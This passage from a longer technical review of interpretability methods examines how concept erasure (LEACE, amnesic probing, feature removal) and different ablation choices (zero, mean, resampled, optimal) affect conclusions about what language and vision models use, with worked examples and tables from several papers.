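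Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit its training data or push activity outside its normal range. DAS trained on artificial reviews also worked on real ones, which makes simple overfitting unlikely. But DAS did overfit when it could use more than one direction. With three directions, the swap reversed only 39.4% of the predictions on real reviews.

The main deletion experiment used one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It included only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

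| Intervention | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at every position and layer | 71% | 62% | 76% |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas only | 18% | 82% | 36% |
| All activity at commas replaced by its average | 17% | 81% | 38% |
| Random directions removed at every position | under 1% | over 99% | under 2% |

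Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the model started 50 points above chance. Removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points (76% of that margin), and removing it only at commas lowered it by 18 points (36%).

The commas account for nearly half of the effect when it is measured by accuracy (18 of the 38 points), but only about a quarter when it is measured by logit difference (18 of 71). The two measures can differ because accuracy depends heavily on reviews whose margins were small to begin with.

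Removing only the sentiment direction at the commas did about as much damage as replacing all the activity there, so nearly everything the commas contribute to this task seems to lie along that direction.

### Where the model keeps sentiment

A comma expresses no sentiment, so the model must have copied the information there from other words. Removing the direction everywhere shows that the classification depends on it, while selective removal locates the information. A researcher who removed sentiment only at words like "terrible" would leave the copies at the commas and underestimate sentiment's importance. In the aircraft classifier, averaging over 49 positions limited what any one of them could contribute, but a language model's attention heads can read a single comma directly.

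Tigges and colleagues measured how much a model's prediction depends on the words of a phrase and how much on the phrase's comma. They used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to predict whether one of the two feels "excited" or "nervous" about an invitation. They replaced the model's activations with those from a story with the preferences reversed, and held the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not draw on other words instead. Replacing the activations for the whole phrase about a preference, including its comma, lowered the logit difference by 75%. Doing this only for the words before the comma lowered it by 38%, and only for the commas by 37%. In these stories, the commas carry about half of the preference information that the model takes from the phrases.

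The punctuation's share of the effect grows with distance. In a version with full stops instead of commas, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases before them. When Tigges and colleagues inserted 22 irrelevant words or word fragments after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15. Deletion at only the emotional words might therefore look nearly complete on short texts but miss more than half of the effect on longer ones.

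The effect of deleting the sentiment direction also depends on the layer. In GPT-2, the word "fail" in "You never fail" has a negative value along this direction in the early layers and a positive one later, after the model has incorporated the context from "never". If the direction were deleted only in the first layer, later layers could write to it again.

Removing the direction at every position and layer still left accuracy 12 points above chance. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction may split into several more specific sentiment features, some of which a single direction could miss.

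### Gender in a classifier of professions

Finding a direction for sentiment requires examples labelled by sentiment, so the researcher has to suspect in advance that the classifier uses it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024; presented at ICLR 2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues instead start from the classifier, and a person identifies the concepts it uses.

They trained a linear classifier on the activity of Pythia-70M to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then applied a method called SHIFT:

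1. Use sparse autoencoders for every layer to find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Inspect each feature, looking at the texts that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most when it is missing.
3. Set the features that have nothing to do with the profession to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data.

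In step 1, a feature's effect is the change in the loss when its strength goes from its normal value to zero. Marks and colleagues estimate this change from the gradient of the loss. They average the gradient over ten points between the two values because a single gradient underestimates the effect in early layers. They then add up each feature's effects over all positions in the text, so each feature appears only once in the circuit.

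Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant. One of the 55 responded to words about women in women's biographies and raised the probability of "husband" and "née". The researchers kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Agreement with gender" in the table is the share of answers that match the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50% on this measure. Because the groups are the same size, the accuracies in the last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

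| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst of the four groups | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
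| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier misclassified about three quarters of the female professors and male nurses, so it was mostly classifying by gender. Removing the 55 features raised accuracy on these groups to 84.5% and lowered it by 7 points on the other two groups. As in the traffic-light test on CLIP, general damage cannot explain so many corrected predictions.

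The fourth row is a demanding comparison because Marks and colleagues used the labels of the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these features did no better overall than removing the ones they chose by their own judgement, and did worse on the worst-performing group. Some of the 55 features may also have carried information about profession.

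The neuron comparison is less convincing because it removed only 55 neurons, which may have been too few. In the same paper's tests on grammar, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), however, contradicts the idea that neuron circuits have to be large.

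### Removing too little or too much

The main objection to erasure tests is that they rarely remove all of one concept and nothing else. The concept may survive in another form, so a small effect does not show that the model ignores it. Removal may also take out correlated information, and losing that information could be what causes a large effect. For example, removing a sentiment direction might also remove information about how strongly a review is worded.

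*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on both counts. Completeness (C) measures how fully it changes the target concept, and selectivity (S) measures how well it preserves other concepts. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention with completeness of 0.9 and selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of only 0.45, and one that does nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these scores to compare four interventions on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. Its method achieved perfect completeness, but another intervention was more selective on one of the grammar tests. The scores come from probes, so they would miss a concept that the model can use but the probes cannot detect.

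### Amnesic probing and random directions

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probe was barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

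Removing a property can mean removing hundreds of directions, which may harm the model whatever they represent. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions, and counted a property as used only if removing it did more damage. Removing 264 directions for coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered BERT's word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

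As a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the property and retrained its final step. If the removal had destroyed only that property, accuracy should recover. It did for part of speech, but for syntactic dependencies (a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object) it reached only 73.8%. Removing 738 directions had evidently destroyed other information too.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and compared the original method with more precise ones. The table gives BERT's word accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

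| Property | Repeated probes | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With repeated probes, the random removal did more damage for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses them. But the random removal is not a useful comparison here. BERT's activity has 768 dimensions, and the method removed 779 directions for dependencies and 765 for fine part of speech. Removing that many random directions erases all or nearly all of the activity.

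LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and all three properties passed the test. The estimated effects also became much smaller. Removing coarse part of speech caused a 21-point drop with repeated probes but only a 4-point drop with LEACE.

Tigges and colleagues' random control is similarly reassuring, because it rules out damage from deleting just any direction. The damage could still come from losing something correlated with sentiment, which the control can't test because a random direction is unlikely to carry much that the model uses.

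### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) is based on a proof about averages. A linear probe can do no better than a constant answer, for any of the usual (convex) training losses, exactly when every group has the same average activity. To remove gender, it is therefore enough to make the average for men equal the average for women. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the activity:

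h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, and W rescales the activity so that it varies equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this removes one direction.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one number in the activity is 0 for every man and −1 or 1, equally often, for women. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from that number, but a later layer that squares it can separate the groups perfectly.

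The guarantee also applies only at the layer where the concept is removed. *Concept scrubbing* removes a concept throughout a model by applying LEACE to each layer in turn. It fits each eraser to activity that the earlier erasers have changed, because erasers fitted separately to the intact model may fail when they act together. In LLaMA-7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser, SAL, raised it to 3.24. *LEACE* attributes the difference to SAL's damage to other information, so using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model uses part of speech.

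### When the concept and the task are correlated

*LEACE* also tests the effect of erasing gender on a classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT's activations for their biographies, which cover many professions. The test measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the activations with gender erased raised the gap to 0.158.

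He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, offer a likely explanation. LEACE equalises the averages of men and women over the whole data set, which can leave them different within each profession. Suppose that there are equally many men and women, that 80% of the men are professors, and that 80% of the women are nurses. The activity consists of one number for profession and one for gender. LEACE sets the gender number to zero and subtracts 0.6 times its old value from the profession number:

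| Person | Profession number | Gender number | Profession number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Female professor | 1 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Male nurse | −1 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

The average for men is now 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0, and the average for women is also 0. But among professors, women have a value of 1.6 and men 0.4, so anyone who knows a person's profession can still tell their gender from the value. He et al. call this insufficient erasure. The erasure is also excessive, because it reduces the distance between male professors and female nurses, who make up 80% of the people, from 2 to 0.8. In real, noisy data, a classifier would confuse these two groups more often.

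He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear erasure whenever the concept and the task are correlated. If men and women had the same average within each profession, their overall averages would differ, because more of the men are professors. Their averages could match both within professions and overall only if the professions had the same average, and then a linear classifier could no longer learn to distinguish the professions.

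Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each task group. In the example, it would delete the gender number and leave the profession number alone. They tested it on image models. On chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis, TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis was about the same as with LEACE.

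In Marks and colleagues' training data, gender and profession coincide completely, with only male professors and female nurses. LEACE would give the two groups the same average and leave a linear classifier nothing to learn from. TC-LEACE could not help either, since no profession includes both men and women. Human judgement of the features supplied information that the labels did not contain. Retraining the classifier was a good test of that judgement, because the classifier could have returned to using gender if the remaining activity had made this easy. Instead, its agreement with gender fell to 52.0%.

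### Erasing more than linear information

Newer methods also try to stop nonlinear probes from recovering a concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the eraser keeps fewer dimensions, which also leaves less room for other information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures this trade-off at successive stages of erasure and finds that it is milder in more capable language models, whose activations separate concepts better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that an autoencoder with two properties blocks every nonlinear probe, under stated conditions on the whole population. It also tests the method on gender in BERT's profession predictions.

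An ablation test only needs to prevent the rest of the model from using a concept, and the rest of the model may be unable to use information that a specially trained network could recover. If only a linear classifier follows the removal, LEACE ensures that its average scores are the same for men and women, although individual scores can still differ by gender within a profession. If many layers follow, a small effect after LEACE could mean either that the model does not use the concept or that it uses it nonlinearly. Repeating the test with a nonlinear eraser can help distinguish these explanations, provided that a control measures how much of any additional damage comes from losing other information.

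## Concepts that are present but do not decide the output

A concept can be readable, meaning that a probe can predict it from a network's activity, even if changing it does not change the network's output. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a grammatical property and how much BERT depended on it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a similar case in a physics network with readable features for "quality". Removing or imposing those features did not change the network's estimate of direction.

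### One graph for the probe and one for the next word

Palit, Draye and colleagues, in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tried to distinguish between the features that make a concept readable and those that determine the next word. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one of their examples, a harassment report quotes an insult and continues "The platform". The model may detect the insult but still predict a harmless next word, such as "removed".

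They studied toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning, which here means whether a question takes several steps to answer or only the recall of one fact. For toxicity, they used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic sentences from a collection that pairs toxic sentences with polite rewordings. The probe direction θ is the difference between the average activity for the two groups, scaled to length 1. The probe score of a text is

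S = θ · x

where x is the activity at the last position of the text in a chosen layer. Later layers can carry a concept forward without adding to it, so the researchers chose a layer where the average score rises steeply. For toxicity this was layer 22, where a probe classified 90.0% of new sentences correctly.

For each prompt, they then did the following:

1. Replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and trace which of its features contribute to the probe score.
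2. Trace which features contribute to the logit of the word the model predicts next.
3. Keep the features that together account for 80% of the estimated effect in each graph.
4. Remove the features found only in the probe graph, only in the logit graph, or in both. Record the probe score and the most probable next word each time.

The table gives the average probe score, with the share of prompts whose predicted word changed in brackets.

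| Concept | Intact | Probe-only features removed | Logit-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by more than half without changing any predicted word, while removing about 347 logit-only features changed every predicted word but barely changed the score. The reasoning scores start negative because the test prompts point away from the probe direction, so a weaker signal moves them closer to zero.

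The split between probe-only and shared features is less clean for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% but changed a quarter of the predicted words, while removing the shared features lowered it by 93% and changed two thirds of the words.

Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate mechanisms, but the shared features are evidence against a complete separation, even for toxicity. Although there were fewer shared features than probe-only features (about 166), removing the shared ones lowered the toxicity score slightly more and changed 38% of the predicted words.

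The number of prompts is also uncertain. The paper reports 50 per concept, but 25% and 67% of 50 are not whole numbers, while 3 and 8 prompts out of 12 would match both percentages. The number affects how to interpret the zeros, because no changes in 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and no changes in 12 with a rate of up to about 22%.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave a similar result for toxicity, but its truthfulness test is uninformative because the probe was right only 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Removing the roughly 11 probe-only features found in that test changed neither the score nor any predicted word.

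### Why the unchanged words prove less than they seem to

Probe-only features are those that appear in the probe graph but not in the logit graph, so Palit and colleagues were selecting features with little estimated effect on the predicted word. Removing these features did have little effect, which is a useful check on the graphs because the estimates could have been wrong. However, this ablation does not test whether the model uses toxicity. Any features that carry toxicity into the output should appear in both graphs, and the ablation leaves those in place.

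The ablation also left 40% of the original toxicity score. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could still recover the target information almost perfectly at one layer after an ablation, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion from that ablation.

Whether a concept affects the output also depends on which output is tested. A model doesn't need to judge toxicity to predict the word after a toxic sentence, since grammar may be enough. It could still use the concept several words later, or when someone asks whether the sentence is offensive.

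Even for that one word, the test records only whether the top choice changed. As in the cat-hat classifier, an ablation could shrink the margin considerably without changing the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that measures of this kind can also exaggerate the importance of a part that changes the top choice only because the margin was already small.

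The graphs are approximations. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70–80% of the variance in the activity they predict. Graph methods add error terms to make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the resulting replacement matches the original model only on the input it was built for. If part of the toxicity signal lies in the error terms, removing transcoder features does not remove that part.

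Tracing also holds the attention patterns fixed. If a toxicity feature affects the answer only by making later attention heads attend to the insult, the logit graph would omit this effect, and the feature could be put in the probe-only group. An ablation that also held attention fixed would miss the effect too.

The 100% figure needs a control. The logit-only group for toxicity was nearly twice as large as the probe-only group, and removing 347 equally active features chosen at random might also change many words. The stable probe score does not rule this out, because damage in layers after the probe cannot affect the probe's score.

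More detailed logit measurements would answer several of these questions. For each prompt, one could record the logit margin between the original word and the highest-scoring alternative. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word probabilities before and after the ablation would show whether the probabilities of any other words changed.

To test whether the model uses the concept, a researcher could ask it whether each sentence is toxic and compare the logits of "yes" and "no". The researcher would remove the probe-only and shared features together until the probe score matched that of the polite rewordings. If the model uses the concept, the difference between the two logits should become similar for toxic and polite sentences.

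### A probe for truth and a True-or-False answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an output that should depend on the concept. They gave a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, factual statements and told it to answer incorrectly with "True" or "False". They counted an answer as changed when the difference between the two words' logits switched sign.

One experiment compared two rankings of the 16,384 features in an SAE for one layer. The first ranked features by how closely their directions aligned with a truth probe, and the second by how strongly the logit difference responded to a small change in each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

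They then removed groups of 16 features. For comparison, they also removed the whole probe direction.

| Removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe score, counting their activity | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
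| Random features | 0.8% |

The model uses the direction the probe found, since removing it changed almost a fifth of the answers. But removing the features most aligned with that direction had only a third of this effect. It also had less effect than removing the features high in both rankings, even though it took away more than twice as much of the activity's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%). Whether a readable concept affects the output can therefore depend on which of its features a researcher removes.

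Every answer remained a valid "True" or "False". The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.11 nats for the features high in both rankings and 0.05 nats for those most aligned with the probe, so the aligned features also had a smaller effect on the whole output.

In a test on 800 statements, the intact model answered "True" to 710 and "False" to 90. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 of the "True" answers to "False", but only 4 of the "False" answers to "True". Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features supply evidence for "True". Alternatively, the features may be active on nearly all statements, so that removing them pushes every answer toward "False", whether or not the statement is true. Averaging the logit differences separately for true and false statements would show which is happening. A general push would lower both averages equally, while a loss of information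 about truth would bring them closer together.

Removing probe directions sometimes has even less effect. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, removing them had about the same effect as removing random directions.

### The bowling videos

Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, examined a 12-layer transformer that classifies videos and assigns the label "Bowling" whatever happens to the ball. The model correctly labelled both a video of a strike and one of a gutter ball, but its internal activity differed between them. The length of this difference grew from about 75 in layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer, which Chereddy interprets as a growing signal for success or failure.

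To test whether the label depends on the most visible parts of the action, he used direct logit attribution to rank the patches by their contribution to "Bowling". Each patch covers a small square of the picture over two frames. Many of the highest-ranked patches in the strike video showed the rolling ball or the ball hitting the pins. He set the top 10%, or 313 patches, to zero.

| Video | "Bowling" before | "Bowling" after | "Throwing ball" before | "Throwing ball" after | Fall in margin |
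|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 17.00 | 16.66 | 9.04 | 9.13 | 0.43 |
| Gutter | 16.52 | 16.50 | 6.38 | 6.63 | 0.27 |

The "Bowling" logit fell by only 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball. In the gutter video, the margin over "Throwing ball" shrank almost entirely because the "Throwing ball" logit rose, which would be missed by checking only the "Bowling" logit. The margin still changed little in both videos, and even in the strike video, "Bowling" remained more than 1,800 times as probable as "Throwing ball".

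### How a large contribution can have a small effect

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes a part's direct effect on a logit from its total effect, which also includes the effect of any resulting changes in later layers. Direct logit attribution estimates the direct effect, and ablation measures the total effect. The two effects can differ greatly.

Removing a patch can leave the output unchanged because other patches supply the same evidence. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.1 to each of ten patches of a bowling lane, and would add 8 to the "Bowling" logit if it attended only to any one of them. Each patch then contributes 0.8, for a total of 8. If the head stops attending to one patch after its removal, the other nine weights rise to 1/9 and the total is still 8. Attribution correctly assigns 0.8 to the missing patch, but removing it doesn't change the total. In the bowling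 videos, 90% of the patches remained, and they may well have shown enough of the lane to identify the activity.

Self-repair can also hide part of a contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the output by only 0.2. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the parts responsible for self-repair often counteract the signal even in the intact model, and that they stop doing so when the signal is removed.

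Another possible problem is that the ranking measured how readable "Bowling" is at each patch, rather than how much each patch contributes to the output. This would be the case if Chereddy multiplied each patch's final activity by the weights for "Bowling", because the classifier never applies those weights to patches. Its final layer reads only the class token, according to Hugging Face's *Video Vision Transformer (ViViT)* documentation. Splitting the outputs of the attention heads by patch, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP, would measure what each patch adds to the class token.

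The layer at which the patches are zeroed matters for the same reason. Zeroing them after the last layer would not have changed the logits. The logits did change, so the zeroing must have happened earlier, but by then the class token may already have contained most of the patch information that affects the logits.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer that counts squares and rectangles. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contained objects, but replacing the activity at those patches with activity from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but swaps did affect the answer. Copying the activity of one object from an image with two objects to the same object in an image with one changed the prediction from 1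 to 2.

### What two videos can show

Zeroing the patches had little effect on the label, so the label does not depend heavily on them. Chereddy argues that this is strong causal evidence that the signal for success or failure works independently of the classification. But he chose the patches by their contribution to "Bowling" and did not check whether zeroing them removed the difference between a strike and a gutter ball, so the label may still depend on the outcome.

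He also copied the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks from the strike video into the gutter video. By his measure, copying one block's output reproduced 38–60% of the final difference between the two runs. However, the measure compares the lengths of two changes and checks only whether they point in broadly the same direction, so two equally long changes 80 degrees apart would count as a full recovery. The test measured internal activity, so it does not show how the copied outputs affected the class logits.

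With one video of each outcome, any difference between the recordings, such as the lighting, camera angle or bowler, could explain the results. A linear probe distinguished the two videos with 100% accuracy from the first layer, before the network had done much processing. Chereddy calls this result misleading and acknowledges that the later signal might also depend on background textures.

A stronger test would use many videos of strikes and gutter balls filmed in the same alleys. The researcher would find the difference in network activity between the two outcomes on some of the videos, remove it from the activity on others, and check that a probe could no longer tell the outcomes apart. If the logits of all 400 classes then stayed the same, the outcome would be readable from the network's activity but not used in its predictions. For the patches, zeroing a random 10% would show whether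 the ones selected by attribution matter more than others.

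## Name completion in GPT-2: how the way of ablating changes the result

Chereddy removed the bowling patches by setting them to zero. Replacing them with average activity, or with activity from another video, might have given a different result. Several teams have ablated the same name-completion circuit in the language model GPT-2 in different ways, and their results show how much the choice of method can matter.

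In this task, a sentence mentions Mary and John and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "Mary". As in the sentiment task, researchers measure a logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested the smallest version of GPT-2 on 100,000 such sentences. The logit difference was positive for 99.3% of them and averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the other one. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, so other words often had a substantial share.

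### A circuit of 26 attention heads

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, each acting only at certain positions in the sentence. The circuit works roughly as follows:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from attending to "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

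The circuit also includes two "negative name movers", which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in isolation by replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three different names, such as Mary, John and Peter. Because no name is repeated, these sentences have no correct answer. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice.

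With only the circuit intact, the logit difference fell by 0.46 to 3.10, or 87% of its original value. The test left all MLP blocks in place, so the 87% is the result for the 26 heads and those blocks together. When Wang and colleagues removed all MLP blocks after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### How the test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the isolation test with small changes.

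| Original test | Changed test | Effect on the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Removes heads (nodes) | Removes connections between heads (edges) | Much higher |
| Uses average activity | Uses activity from one other sentence | Lower |
| Distinguishes between positions | Treats all positions alike | Lower |
| Divides the average differences | Averages the percentages for each sentence | Much higher |

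The first change matters because a proposed circuit includes connections as well as heads. When researchers remove only the heads outside the circuit, each remaining head still sends its output to all the others, including along connections outside the circuit. Removing those connections too tests the proposed circuit more exactly. With average activity and separate positions, this test gave a median score well over 100%, so the removed connections must have been lowering the logit difference overall.

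The last change affects only how the score is calculated. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 and 4. Both average 3, so dividing one average by the other gives a score of 100%. If we instead calculate a score for each sentence, we get 200% and 80%, which average 140%.

Scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A small denominator can produce such numbers. For example, if the intact model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. But the middle half of the scores was also widely spread, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

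They also studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its correct circuit should be known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections carries information that the program uses only to tell positions apart. Replacing that information with activity from another input (resampling) changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. Setting it to zero destroys the information, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

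A mismatch in ablation had distorted an earlier comparison of three automatic search methods. The methods used resampling, but the researchers had scored them against the circuit defined by zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to remove connections instead of heads and scored all three against the circuit defined by resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

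For name completion, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences is better if the circuit only needs to explain which name the model outputs.

### Zero, average and resampled activity

Zero ablation assumes that zero is neutral but, as with the sentiment direction, it may not be. Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to measure this. They studied language models that judge statements true or false, and described every replacement as a dose of the evidence that a neuron normally supplies:

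dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, and m is the midpoint between the neuron's values for a statement and for a version of it with the opposite truth value. Δ is the neuron's value for the opposite version minus its value for the statement. A dose of 1 leaves the evidence unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the evidence for the opposite answer.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false version. The midpoint is 4, and for the true statement Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2. This replaces the evidence that the statement is true with twice the usual evidence that it is false, instead of leaving no evidence either way.

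Mean ablation relies on the average being neutral. A replacement value of 4 would be neutral for this pair, but the neuron may never take that value. The average over many statements can also be far from a particular pair's midpoint. If another pair has values of 5.2 and 5.0, replacing the first with 4 gives a dose of −11.

Resampling replaces a neuron's value with the one it takes on another real input, and assumes that the new value is compatible with the rest of the current activity. Suppose two neurons are always both 1 or both −1. Resampling one of them can produce 1 and −1 together, which never occurs without resampling. The new value also carries evidence about the other input, so resampling can push the model toward a particular wrong answer.

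*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce activity outside the network's normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. The choice of replacement value can even reverse a conclusion. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling gave opposite results for the same neurons.

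### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a part's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(x), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's output for input x, M_a(x) is its output when the ablated part is fixed at the value a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson start with a at the part's average value and adjust it step by step to reduce L.

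They argue that a replacement can harm the model either by deleting information about the input or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Any constant deletes everything the part conveys about the input, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The constant that does the least damage therefore gives the closest estimate of the damage from deletion alone.

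Resampling from unrelated inputs cannot do less damage on average than the best single replacement value, because its expected damage is an average over many possible replacement values.

Li and Janson compared the ablation methods on single attention heads and MLP blocks in the name-completion task. Their reference method, counterfactual ablation, replaces a component's activity with its activity on the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so this should cause little spoofing.

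| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled from another sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical part, spoofing caused about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths from zero ablation. Zero ablation also ranks the parts differently, as its low correlation shows.

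The ablation method also matters when testing a circuit in isolation. For circuits with 1,000 connections, replacing activity outside the circuit with optimal constants gave an output 62% closer to the intact model's than using averages did, and 88% closer than using resampled activity.

Optimal constants can still put the network in a state that no real input produces, because the definition doesn't require the ablated part to take that value on a real input. Li and Janson acknowledge that every available constant may carry some misleading information. In an isolation test, the constants can also help the circuit by supplying any information that is the same in all sentences, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. They can't supply the information about which name to choose in a given sentence.

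### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the task to fail. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

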